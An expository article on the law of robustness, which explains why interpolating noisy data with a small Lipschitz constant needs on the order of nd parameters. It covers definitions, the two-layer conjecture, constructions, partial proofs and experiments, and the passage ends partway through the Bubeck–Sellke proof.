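# The law of robustness: why fitting noisy data smoothly takes more parameters

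## Fitting data, fitting noise and varying smoothly

The law of robustness is a family of theorems in the theory of machine learning. The theorems concern models that fit noisy training data very closely, and they relate the number of adjustable parameters in such a model to how sharply its output can change when its input changes a little. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved the best-known version in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n training examples, but if the inputs have d dimensions, a model that fits the examples and also varies gently needs on the order of nd. (The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a condition on how the inputs are distributed, which a later section defines.)

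Neural networks often have far more parameters than they seem to need to fit their data, and many of them misclassify inputs that someone has altered imperceptibly. If the law of robustness applies to such networks, a network needs some of the seemingly excess parameters to resist small alterations.

### Training data and label noise

A training set is a list of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each input xᵢ is a vector of d numbers, such as the brightness values of an image with d pixels, and each label yᵢ is a single number. A parametrized model is a family of functions with p adjustable numbers, the parameters; setting all p of them picks out one function f. Training is a search for settings that make the error on the training set small. The error here is the mean squared error,

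(1/n) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

A function interpolates the data when this error is zero, so that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i.

An input rarely determines its label completely. Two people may read a smudged digit differently, and instruments have measurement error. The noise level σ² = E[Var(y | x)] is the variance that remains in the label once the input is known, averaged over inputs. It is also the lowest mean squared error that any predictor can reach on new data, which it does by outputting the average label at each input.

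Suppose a rule g assigns each input its true class, +1 or −1, and an annotator then reverses each label independently with probability 1/10. At a given x the label has mean 0.9·g(x) − 0.1·g(x) = 0.8·g(x) and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so σ² = 0.36. Take 1,000 training examples, of which exactly 100 have reversed labels. The predictor 0.8·g(x) has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 on each of the 900 clean examples and 1.8² = 3.24 on each of the 100 reversed ones, which averages to 0.36. The table compares this predictor with three others. The last two differ from 0.8·g(x) only at isolated training points, so they predict equally well on new inputs.

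| Predictor | Training error | Expected error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| g(x), the true class | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8·g(x), the average label | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8·g(x), but matching the label at 56 of the reversed points | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.8·g(x), but matching the label at all 1,000 training points | 0 | 0.36 |

Any predictor chosen without seeing the labels has an expected training error of at least 0.36. With n examples, the actual training error typically differs from the expected one by roughly 1/√n. To get below 0.36 by a fixed margin ε on a large training set, the parameters have to adapt to the annotator's particular mistakes. Fitting below the noise level means reaching a training error of at most σ² − ε. Interpolation is the extreme case. If the annotator tosses a fair coin for each label, σ² rises to 1, the best prediction is 0 everywhere, and any improvement on the training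 set is pure memorization.

Ordinary neural networks can easily memorize random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomized the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. An Inception-type image network with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing gives. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only a share of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label at every share they tried, and test error rose steadily as the share grew. So standard training commonly brings training error below the noise level, at least on data sets of this size.

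### How steep a function is

The Lipschitz constant of f, written L or Lip(f), is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs:

Lip(f) = sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖, over all x ≠ x′,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance. It is the steepest slope that f has anywhere. A linear function w·x has constant ‖w‖, and a function with a sudden jump has no finite constant at all.

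A small constant protects predictions. Let f classify inputs by its sign, and suppose f(x) = 1. If x′ lies closer to x than 1/L, then

|f(x′) − 1| ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ < 1,

so f(x′) is still positive. Nobody can flip the predicted class without moving the input by at least 1/L. With L = 2 the safe radius is 1/2; with L = 200 it is 1/200. For a classifier that computes one score per class and picks the highest, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the corresponding radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L.

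An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name, reported such inputs for deep image classifiers, and connected them to Lipschitz constants. A small enough bound on the constant guarantees that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, but a large bound doesn't establish whether one exists.

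The guarantee concerns only stability, and a stable prediction can be wrong. If f interpolates the careless annotator's labels with L = 2, then f gives the wrong class throughout a ball of radius 1/2 around each reversed example. The Lipschitz constant also means little unless the scale of the output is fixed. As von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness*, multiplying a score function by ten multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten and changes none of its predictions. Labels of ±1 fix the scale for a function that interpolates, because its output has to equal 1 or −1 at every training point.

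The law of robustness is about the true value of L, which can't be read directly off a trained network. A quick way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of the separate layers, but the result can be far too high. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) gives the example of a small network that computes |x|, for which the true constant is 1 and the product is 2. For functions that oscillate, the discrepancy grows without limit.

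### Robust at the data, steep elsewhere

A small Lipschitz constant is sufficient for robustness, but not necessary. For example, the function f(x) = 100x, with its values clipped to [−1, 1], fits two training points on a line, one at −1 with label −1 and one at +1 with label +1. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, so the argument above certifies a radius of only 1/100. Yet either training point can move a distance of 1 before the sign of f changes, because f is steep only near zero, where there are no data. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes the limiting case, in which a hyperplane separates two points of opposite class. The classifier is robust at each point out to half the distance between them, even though its slope at the hyperplane is infinite.

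A small slope near a data point is enough to protect it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) therefore require the slope bound only inside the ball they want to protect, and the argument for the radius 1/L still holds. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same distinction between slope near the data and slope elsewhere to argue against the common inference that large weights make predictions fragile. The distinction also matters for the law of robustness, because a lower bound on L shows that f is steep somewhere, but not whether it is steep near the data. Robust memorization, giving the right label throughout a small ball around every training point, is a weaker demand than a small L and has its own parameter requirement.

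### Smooth fits exist

Noisy data can be fitted with a small Lipschitz constant L if points with opposite labels are far enough apart. Two training points with opposite labels at distance c require L ≥ 2/c, because f has to rise from −1 to 1 between them. Huster and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only obstacle to a small constant. If every pair of oppositely labelled points is more than c apart, some function with constant 2/c has the right sign everywhere within c/2 of every training point. They construct it by putting a cone on each training point, with height 1 (pointing down for a negative label) and base radius c/2, and setting the function to zero everywhere else.

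Images of different classes are usually far apart. Huster and colleagues report that for 95% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the nearest image of a different class is at least 4.06 away. For CIFAR-10 the figure is 4.58. Leaving aside the closest 5%, a function with a Lipschitz constant of about 0.5 could fit either dataset. Label noise makes a smooth fit harder, because an example with a flipped label has a different label from its neighbours in its own class, which are usually closer. In high dimensions, a smooth fit can still be possible. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, consider inputs drawn at random from the unit sphere. When d is large and n is at most polynomial in d, all pairs of inputs are very likely at least 1 apart, so a function with a constant of about 2 can fit any labels, even random ones.

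### The classical count of parameters

The model must also be large enough to contain such a function. For fitting alone, an old rule of thumb is that n examples require n parameters, because interpolation imposes n equations, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and solving n equations generally takes n unknowns. For example, a polynomial with n coefficients can fit any n points with distinct horizontal positions, and a linear model w·x with d parameters can fit up to d examples if the inputs are linearly independent.

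Neural networks come close to this economy. Zhang and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer can give any labels to any n distinct inputs with 2n + d parameters. The network has the form

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·x − bⱼ, 0),

where the direction a accounts for d parameters and the weights wⱼ and offsets bⱼ for n each. Choose a so that the numbers a·xᵢ are all different, sort the examples by these numbers, and place each bⱼ just below the j-th of them. The first term is then active at every example, the second at every example but the first, and so on. Now set w₁ to fit the first label, w₂ to correct the second without disturbing the first, and carry on to the end. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, prove that deeper networks of any fixed depth also manage with a number of parameters proportional to n.

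Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k - 1)/2 Parameters*, proves a lower bound on the number of parameters needed to fit every labelling of a sample. For certain classes of analytic functions with p parameters, there are whole regions of possible samples of 2p + 2 points on which no choice of parameters produces some of the labellings. However, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that a network can memorize n mildly separated points with only about √n parameters. Their construction packs many bits into each weight, and they prove that any network with so few parameters has to do the same. The rule that fitting n points takes about n parameters is therefore best read as applying to parameters of ordinary precision.

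The count is also for a single output. A classifier with K classes has K outputs, so it has nK equations to satisfy. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues tested this by training networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits in ten classes. Training error reached zero at around 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons.

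### Why larger networks were a puzzle

In the classical account, using far more parameters than equations should hurt performance on new data. A model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data, and one with too many fits the noise, so test error first falls and then rises as parameters are added. But large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Fitting CIFAR-10 means satisfying at most 600,000 equations, and the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained had 1.65 million parameters. It fitted the true training labels perfectly and still classified up to 89% of test images correctly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call the general problem of explaining such results the generalization puzzle. The classical theory relies on guarantees that test error stays close to training error, which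 can't hold when a model fits noisy labels perfectly. If a fraction q of labels is wrong at random, such a model has zero training error but an error rate of at least q on new data, however large the training set.

Belkin and colleagues found that the U is only the first half of a longer curve. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with sums of N random waves, adjusting only the coefficients. Test error was worst at N = 10,000, exactly where interpolation first becomes possible, and there the model had no predictive value at all. Beyond that point the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. This is double descent, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a recent review, still finds no complete theory of it outside simple models. (Not every large network was past the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimate that ImageNet, with about a million images in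 a thousand classes, may need 10⁹ parameters for interpolation, more than many image networks of the time had.)

They explain the second descent by smoothness. At the threshold, essentially one function fits the data, and it tends to be far from smooth. A larger family contains many interpolating functions, some of them smoother, and training tends to find these. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, raising the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 gave a visibly smoother curve and cut the norm of its coefficients from about 695 to about 159. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such explanations are incomplete, because no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual interpolating function to good predictions. Whether or not that objection holds, a narrower question about size can be settled mathematically.

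The output of the network with 2n + d parameters depends on x only through a·x. For n random points on the unit sphere and a of unit length, the values of a·x lie mostly in an interval of width about 1/√d, so neighbouring values are typically about 1/(n√d) apart. Wherever two neighbours have opposite labels, f changes by 2 over that distance, so L is at least of order n√d. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, n√d is more than a million. The function made of cones has a Lipschitz constant of about 2 on the same random points, but specifying it requires storing every training input and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, or about 47 million with MNIST's dimensions.

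Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj asked how many more parameters a model needs to fit data stably than to fit it at all, and conjectured an answer for networks with one hidden layer. Of the two constructions, one uses about 120,000 parameters but its fit is too steep to be useful, and the other fits smoothly by storing the data outright, which takes 47 million. How many fewer parameters could a cleverer model use and still fit the data smoothly?

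## The conjecture for networks with one hidden layer

Bubeck and colleagues proposed an answer for the simplest neural networks that can fit arbitrary data. A two-layer network with m neurons computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · ψ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), j = 1, …, m.

Neuron j has a weight vector wⱼ of d numbers, an offset bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The activation ψ is a fixed function of one variable, most often the ReLU, ψ(t) = max(t, 0). Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so a network with m neurons has p = m(d + 2) parameters, or roughly md.

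In the conjecture, the n training inputs are independent random points on the unit sphere (or Gaussian points of about the same length). Each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the inputs, so the data have no pattern and the noise level σ² is 1. The Lipschitz constant L is measured over pairs of inputs on the sphere.

### The two conjectures

The main conjecture is a lower bound. For any Lipschitz activation there should be a constant c > 0 such that, with high probability over the data, every two-layer network with m neurons that fits the data has

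L ≥ c·√(n/m).

The conjecture is hard to prove because it covers every network that fits the data, including ones that no training procedure would find, such as networks with enormous weights that almost cancel.

A companion conjecture is that networks can reach this rate. If n is at most polynomial in d, then for any m between about n/d and n, some network with m neurons and a suitable activation should fit the data with L ≤ C·√(n/m). If both conjectures hold, √(n/m) is the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, up to a constant factor. Since p is about md, this rate is about √(nd/p).

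The range of m runs from about n/d to about n. With far fewer than n/d neurons, the network has fewer parameters than there are labels to fit. Adding neurons beyond n can barely reduce L, because points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, so any fit has L ≥ 1. The table gives the conjectured rate for n = 10,000 and d = 100, leaving out the unknown constants c and C.

| Neurons m | Training points per neuron | Parameters | √(n/m) |
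|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,200 | 10 |
| 400 | 25 | 40,800 | 5 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 255,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,020,000 | 1 |

With m = n/d = 100 neurons the rate is √d = 10, and with m = n neurons it is 1. Halving the Lipschitz constant takes four times as many neurons, and reducing it from order √d to order 1 takes d times as many. A smooth fit would therefore need roughly one neuron for every training point, while fitting the data without requiring smoothness needs one for every d points.

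### Fitting with about n/d neurons

*Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) credits the result for fitting the data without requiring smoothness to Eric Baum, who proved it in 1988 for neurons that output only 0 or 1. The paper extends it to ReLU networks with arbitrary real labels, for which 4·⌈n/d⌉ neurons are enough (400 in the example).

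The construction handles d training points at a time. A hyperplane passes through all d of them and, unless the data are specially arranged, misses every other training point. Four ReLU neurons can produce a function that takes any desired values at the d points and is zero outside a thin slab around the hyperplane. The sum of n/d such functions fits all the data.

But the slab has to be very thin, which on random data makes L at least of order n√d, as for the network with 2n + d parameters. In the example, n√d is 100,000. If the companion conjecture is right, a network of about the same size could fit the same data with L around 10.

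### Smooth networks

With one neuron per training point, a smooth fit is easy. A cap is the part of the sphere close to a given point. Put a cap on each training point and let one ReLU neuron be active only there:

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · 10 · max(xᵢ·x − 0.9, 0).

At xᵢ the i-th neuron outputs 10 × 0.1 = 1, and multiplying by yᵢ gives the right label. The caps don't overlap as long as every inner product xᵢ·xⱼ between different training points is below 0.62. For 10,000 random points in 100 dimensions, the largest of the 50 million inner products is typically about 0.5, so this holds. Then at most one neuron is active at any input, and the slope along the sphere never exceeds 10·√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.4. That makes L less than 7, however large n and d are. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) gives a version with wider caps and a constant below 5, which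 works when all inner products between different training points are at most 1/8 in absolute value.

At the other extreme, a single linear neuron can fit all n data points if d is several times larger than n. In high dimensions random points are nearly perpendicular, so the vector w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ nearly satisfies w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every i, and a small correction makes the fit exact. The length of w is about √n, which is the conjectured rate for m = 1.

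Bubeck and colleagues combine the two ideas to cover the sizes in between. They split the data into groups of r = n/m points with the same label and give each group one neuron. Some vector w of length about √r satisfies w·x = 1 at every point of the group. At all other training points, w·x is of order √(r/d), which is below 1/2 if r is smaller than d by a logarithmic factor. The neuron 2·max(w·x − 1/2, 0) then outputs 1 on its own group and 0 on the rest of the training set.

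Each neuron has a slope of about 2√r, in line with the conjectured √(n/m), but neurons for different groups can be active at the same input. At the worst inputs, about r of them are active together. Their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and each about √r long, so their sum has length about √r·√r = r. The construction therefore gives a Lipschitz constant of order n/m, up to a logarithm, rather than √(n/m). With 25 points per neuron, the constant is of order 25, while the conjectured rate is 5.

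When n is close to an even power of d, a different construction reaches the conjectured rate with only about n/d neurons. It uses the activation ψ(t) = t^q, with q even and n of order d^q, and starts from

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · (xᵢ·x)^q.

At a training point xᵢ, the i-th term is exactly yᵢ. The other terms have random signs and sizes around d^(−q/2), so they add up to an error of order √(n/d^q), which is small if n is a small enough fraction of d^q. The fit is therefore approximate. This form of f uses n neurons, but f can be rewritten with far fewer.

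For q = 2 the rewriting is ordinary linear algebra. The function is f(x) = xᵀAx with A = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, a symmetric d × d matrix. Such a matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors uₖ with eigenvalues λₖ, so

f(x) = Σₖ λₖ · (uₖ·x)²,

which is a network with d neurons. For larger q, the coefficients of f form a tensor, an array with q indices, and a decomposition of the tensor into about d^(q−1) simple pieces does the same job. Because n is of order d^q, this comes to about n/d neurons, and the slope on the sphere is of order √d, as conjectured.

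With n = 10,000 = 100² and q = 2, the eigenvalues of A range from about −20 to 20, and f has a slope of up to about 40 on the sphere. The error from the other terms has a variance of about 3, so f itself does not count as a fit. Multiplying f by 1/4 lowers the training error to about 0.75, well below the noise level of 1. The scaled function has 100 neurons and a Lipschitz constant of about 10.

The companion conjecture is thus settled at m = n, and in an approximate form at m ≈ n/d when n is near an even power of d. Shmalo describes the range between them as still open for two-layer networks. One reason for optimism is that other functions with the same number of parameters reach the rate. Bubeck and Sellke first project the inputs onto a fixed subspace of D dimensions, with D at least of order log n, and then put a smooth bump on each projected training point. The resulting function has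 about nD parameters. Projection shrinks distances by a factor of about √(D/d), so the bumps must be steeper by √(d/D), which equals √(nd/p). In the example, D = 25 gives about 260,000 parameters and a constant of order 2, much the same as in the third row of the table. But these bumps are not sums of m neurons, so the argument does not carry over to two-layer networks.

### Partial proofs of the lower bound

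Bubeck and colleagues proved three weaker versions of the main conjecture. The most general one replaces L by a quantity that is easier to control. Collect the weight vectors in an m × d matrix W and the output weights in a vector a. If the slope of ψ is at most 1, then

L ≤ ‖a‖ · ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. They show that this product is at least of order √(n/m) for any network that fits random data.

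The proof is short if we leave the offsets aside. A single neuron with a weight vector of length 1 can't match random labels well. With high probability, Σᵢ yᵢψ(w·xᵢ) is at most of order √n for all such w at once. A network that fits the data has Σᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ) = n, so its total weight Σⱼ |aⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖ must be at least of order n/√n = √n. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues prove this bound, with an explicit constant, for networks that fit the labels even approximately. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total weight is also at most √m·‖a‖·‖W‖, so ‖a‖·‖W‖ is at least of order √(n/m).

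This version is limited because ‖a‖·‖W‖, like other products of layer constants, can be far larger than L, for example when two neurons with huge weights nearly cancel. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness in random features and neural tangent regimes*, notes that a lower bound on an upper bound for L therefore has no useful consequence for the conjecture. I think this slightly understates the result's value as evidence, since it rules out one simple way of certifying that a small network is smooth.

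The version for n ≈ d concerns L itself and holds for every activation. A network with m < d neurons depends on x only through the m numbers wⱼ·x. Let P be the projection onto the space that the weight vectors span, which has at most m dimensions. Then f(x) = f(Px), and for two training points with opposite labels,

2 = |f(Px) − f(Px′)| ≤ L · ‖Px − Px′‖.

If some such pair has projections close together, L must be large. A fixed projection onto m dimensions shrinks a random point to a length of about √(m/d). Here P depends on the data, because the weights do. But when n is at least d, random data are spread evenly enough over all directions that the average of ‖Pxᵢ‖² is at most a constant times m/d for every P at once. Most points, including some from each class, therefore have projections of length at most of order √(m/d), so L is at least of order √(d/m).

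When n ≈ d, the bound √(d/m) matches the conjectured √(n/m). For larger n, it quickly becomes too weak to be useful. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, for example, a network needs about 100 neurons just to fit the data. At m = 100, √(d/m) is 1, and any fit already requires at least that much.

The remaining version covers larger data sets, but only polynomial activations: it establishes the conjecture for degree q when n ≈ d^q. The case ψ(t) = t² without offsets shows why. Any such network computes xᵀTx for some symmetric matrix T. If it fits the data, then

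n = Σᵢ yᵢ · xᵢᵀTxᵢ = ⟨T, A⟩ ≤ ‖T‖_F · ‖A‖_F,

where A is the matrix from the construction above, ⟨T, A⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For random data ‖A‖_F is about √n, so ‖T‖_F is at least about √n. The squares of the d eigenvalues of T then add up to at least n, and one eigenvalue has size √(n/d) or more. In the direction of its eigenvector, |f| reaches √(n/d). Every training point is within distance 2 of that input and has |f| = 1, which gives

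L ≥ (√(n/d) − 1)/2.

With d = 100 and n = 5,000, which is close to the most points a quadratic function of this kind can fit, L is at least about 3. Using more than 100 neurons doesn't lower this bound, because 100 can already produce every possible T.

None of these arguments covers a ReLU network with n much larger than d, which is the case closest to practice. In *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021), Husain and Balle announced a proof for networks with bounded weights, but they withdrew the paper within a month because its main result did not resolve the conjecture as claimed. Bubeck and Sellke proved the bounded-weight case later that year as part of their general theorem. In 2026, Shmalo proved the bound for ReLU networks with arbitrary weights, up to a logarithmic factor.

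### Experiments with random data

Bubeck and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on random data of this kind. As a stand-in for L, they used the maximum random gradient, which is the largest ‖∇f(z)‖ over a sample of random points z. Over many combinations of n, d and m, it grew roughly in line with √(n/m). At the two ends of the range, as d increased, it stayed roughly constant for networks with m = n and rose roughly in proportion to √d for networks with m = 10n/d.

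They needed a stand-in for L because L is hard to compute. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness result to other ways of measuring distance. Gradients are easier to compute, but L is the largest gradient norm over all inputs, so the largest one in a sample can't exceed L and may be smaller.

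In the cap network above, with n = 10,000 and d = 100, a random point on the sphere lands in one of the caps with probability below 10⁻³⁰, and the function is flat everywhere else. A sample of a million random points would almost certainly give a maximum gradient of exactly 0, although the true Lipschitz constant is above 4. Bubeck and Sellke point out more generally that some functions fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient.

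A large sampled gradient guarantees a large L, so the rise with √d is solid evidence that those particular small networks are steep. The flat trend at m = n is weaker evidence of smoothness, because the sample may have missed the steep places, but the cap construction already proves that a smooth fit is possible there. No experiment of this type can establish the main conjecture, which covers every network that fits the data, not only those that training finds.

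For trained networks the underestimate may be modest. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on three overlapping clusters of points in the plane, where they could search the whole input region. The largest gradient was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points covering the region, while the product of the layer norms was 389.1. They also tested ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, at points between the training images with the largest gradients, and the gradient norms rose by less than a factor of two. Both estimates came from sampling at or near the training data, where a trained classifier tends to be steepest. Points drawn at random from a high-dimensional sphere are usually far from all the training data, so the maximum random gradient may be a larger underestimate.

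Shmalo ran a small test that trained networks to fit noisy data smoothly. The data were 192 random points in 24 dimensions with random labels. Training pushed the mean squared error below 1/2 while penalizing an upper bound on L. The gradient sample included the training points and 6,000 random points on the sphere. Networks with 24, 96 and 384 neurons had maximum gradients of 5.52, 4.88 and 4.75, while √(n/m) fell from 2.83 to 1.41 to 0.71. The lower bound holds easily, but the networks became smoother much more slowly than the conjectured rate. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since L cannot fall below a constant however wide the network is. The rest may be due to the training, which used an imperfect penalty and did not reach the true minimum.

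## The general theorem and its proof

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had tried to bound what the whole set of two-layer networks can do. Bubeck and Sellke instead start with a single smooth function, chosen without seeing the data. In high dimensions, this function is so unlikely to fit the noisy labels by luck that even an enormous family of smooth functions probably contains none that fits. The argument hardly uses the form of the functions, so it covers deep networks as well as two-layer ones.

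### Isoperimetry

The proof needs one property of the inputs. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−d·t² / (2cL²)).

Here x is a random input and E f is the average of f over all inputs. The output of f therefore has tails like those of a Gaussian with standard deviation L·√(c/d), however complicated f is. If L and c stay fixed while d grows, f becomes nearly constant on most inputs.

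The standard example is the Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates of variance 1/d, which satisfies the condition with c = 1 and whose typical inputs have length about 1. The uniform distribution on the unit sphere also satisfies it, with a constant c that doesn't depend on d. Take d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and f(x) = 10·x₁, which has L = 10. On the sphere, f ranges from −10 to 10. But each coordinate of a random point typically has magnitude about 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018, so |f| is usually around 0.18. The probability that |f| reaches 1 is at most 2·exp(−15.36), about 4 in ten million.

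Isoperimetry is named after the old geometric problem of enclosing a given volume with the least surface. Von Berg and colleagues describe the high-dimensional version, in which the share of inputs farther than r from a set A falls off like exp(−d·r²) if A holds a fixed share of the probability. Let A be the half of the inputs on which f is lowest. Almost every other input lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of A, and f can rise by at most L·r over a distance r. So f is rarely more than a few multiples of L/√d above its median and, by the same reasoning, rarely that far below it.

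Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for bounded random variables, already gives 2·exp(−t²/2) for any function with values between −1 and 1, whatever the distribution of the inputs. As von Berg and colleagues point out, isoperimetry improves on this only if L is below √(d/c), which is about 55 in the example. The units of the inputs also matter, because doubling every input multiplies c by four and halves the Lipschitz constant of any function that makes the same predictions. The next section covers which realistic distributions satisfy the condition.

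### The theorem

Bubeck and Sellke fix a margin ε and a failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1, and make these assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Labels lie between −1 and 1, and the noise level σ² is positive.
- The inputs follow a c-isoperimetric distribution, or a mixture of k such distributions, and n·ε² ≥ 10⁴·k·log(8k/δ).
- The model is a family of functions f_w, where the parameter vector w ranges over a set of diameter at most W in p-dimensional space. Changing w to w′ changes the output by at most J·‖w − w′‖ at every input.
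- The dimension d is at least a constant times cL²σ²/ε², where L is the Lipschitz bound in the conclusion.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, every f in the family with a training error of at most σ² − ε has

Lip(f) ≥ (ε / (C·σ·√c)) · √( nd / (p·log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)) ),

where C is an absolute constant. If c is constant too, this is (ε/σ)·√(nd/p) up to logarithms. For a fixed margin, a fit with a bounded Lipschitz constant therefore needs p to be at least of order nd, again up to logarithms.

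The conclusion holds for all functions in the family at once, so it applies no matter how someone found f. Even a training method that favours smooth functions can't find a smooth fit in a small family, because the theorem shows that none exists.

The theorem requires noise in the labels. If the true label were a smooth function of the input, such as x₁, a linear model with d parameters could fit any number of examples with L = 1. The theorem also requires some bound on the parameters, since a single real number of unlimited size could index a list of all the functions one might need. The bound can be loose, because W and J enter only through a logarithm.

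The assumption on d involves the L of the conclusion, and substituting that L turns it into the condition on size that p·log(1 + 60WJ/ε) be at least of order n. Models that can fit n noisy labels generally meet this condition. In the conference version of the paper, Bubeck and Sellke do without the assumption and get ε in place of ε/σ. Labels between −1 and 1 have σ ≤ 1, so ε/σ gives the stronger result, and a much stronger one when there is little noise.

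### The proof for coin-toss labels

The idea is easiest to see when each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the input. We say that f fits the data if f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 wherever the label is +1 and f(xᵢ) ≤ −1 wherever it is −1. Clipping such an f to [−1, 1] makes it equal every label exactly and can't increase its Lipschitz constant, so we can assume that f takes values in [−1, 1].

Choose f before drawing the data, and write m for its average E f. At an input with label +1, f has to be 1 − m above its average. At an input with label −1, it has to be 1 + m below. Isoperimetry makes each of these deviations unlikely, and since the inputs are independent, the probabilities multiply. The exponents contain the squared deviations, which for equal numbers of positive and negative labels add up to

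(n/2)·(1 − m)² + (n/2)·(1 + m)² = n·(1 + m²) ≥ n.

Therefore

P(f fits) ≤ 2ⁿ · exp(−nd / (2cL²)).

The average of f can't be close to both 1 and −1, so a smooth f almost never produces both labels. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 10, each example contributes a factor of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. For n = 50,000 examples, the probability of a fit is below 10⁻³¹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

Training, of course, chooses f after seeing the data. A union bound takes care of this. The probability that at least one of N functions fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, N·2ⁿ·exp(−nd/(2cL²)). This is tiny unless

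log N + n·log 2 ≥ nd / (2cL²).

There are 2ⁿ possible labellings, and N functions can fit at most N of them. A family with a reasonable chance of fitting random labels therefore has log N of at least about n·log 2, which makes the left side at most about 2·log N. Solving for L gives

L ≥ ½ · √( nd / (c·log N) ).

This is already the law of robustness, with log N in place of p. If a computer stores each of p parameters in 32 bits, the model can represent at most 2³²ᵖ functions, so log N is at most about 22p.

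### Fits below the noise level correlate with the noise

Real labels have a pattern as well as noise, and a fit below the noise level needn't be exact. Let g(x) now stand for the average label at x, and let zᵢ = yᵢ − g(xᵢ) be the noise in the i-th label. Whatever the input, zᵢ averages zero, and its mean square over all inputs is σ². Expanding the training error of f gives

(1/n)·Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² = (1/n)·Σᵢ zᵢ² − (2/n)·Σᵢ zᵢ·(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) + (1/n)·Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))².

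The last sum is never negative. In a large sample, the average of zᵢ² is at least σ² − ε/6, and the average of zᵢ·g(xᵢ) is at least −ε/6. Bubeck and Sellke show that one or the other fails with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/512). Neither statement involves f. If both hold and the training error is at most σ² − ε, rearranging the terms leaves

(1/n)·Σᵢ zᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ ε/4.

So a function can get below the noise level only by correlating with the noise.

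When the annotator reverses one label in ten, the average label g(x) is 0.8 times the true class. The noise is then 0.2 times the true class at a clean label and −1.8 times at a reversed one. The average of zᵢ·f(xᵢ) is 0 for the predictor g(x), whose error equals the noise level. It is 0.18 for a predictor that matches 56 of the 100 reversed labels and equals g(x) elsewhere, and 0.36 for one that matches every label.

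### One smooth function rarely correlates with the noise

Now choose f in advance again, with values clipped to the range from −1 to 1 and average m. Write f(xᵢ) as m plus the fluctuation f(xᵢ) − m. The constant m contributes m times the average noise, which is below ε/8 for every f at once except with probability 2·exp(−nε²/512). (This step replaces the balance between positive and negative labels in the coin-toss case.) The fluctuations have to supply the rest:

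(1/n)·Σᵢ zᵢ·(f(xᵢ) − m) ≥ ε/8.

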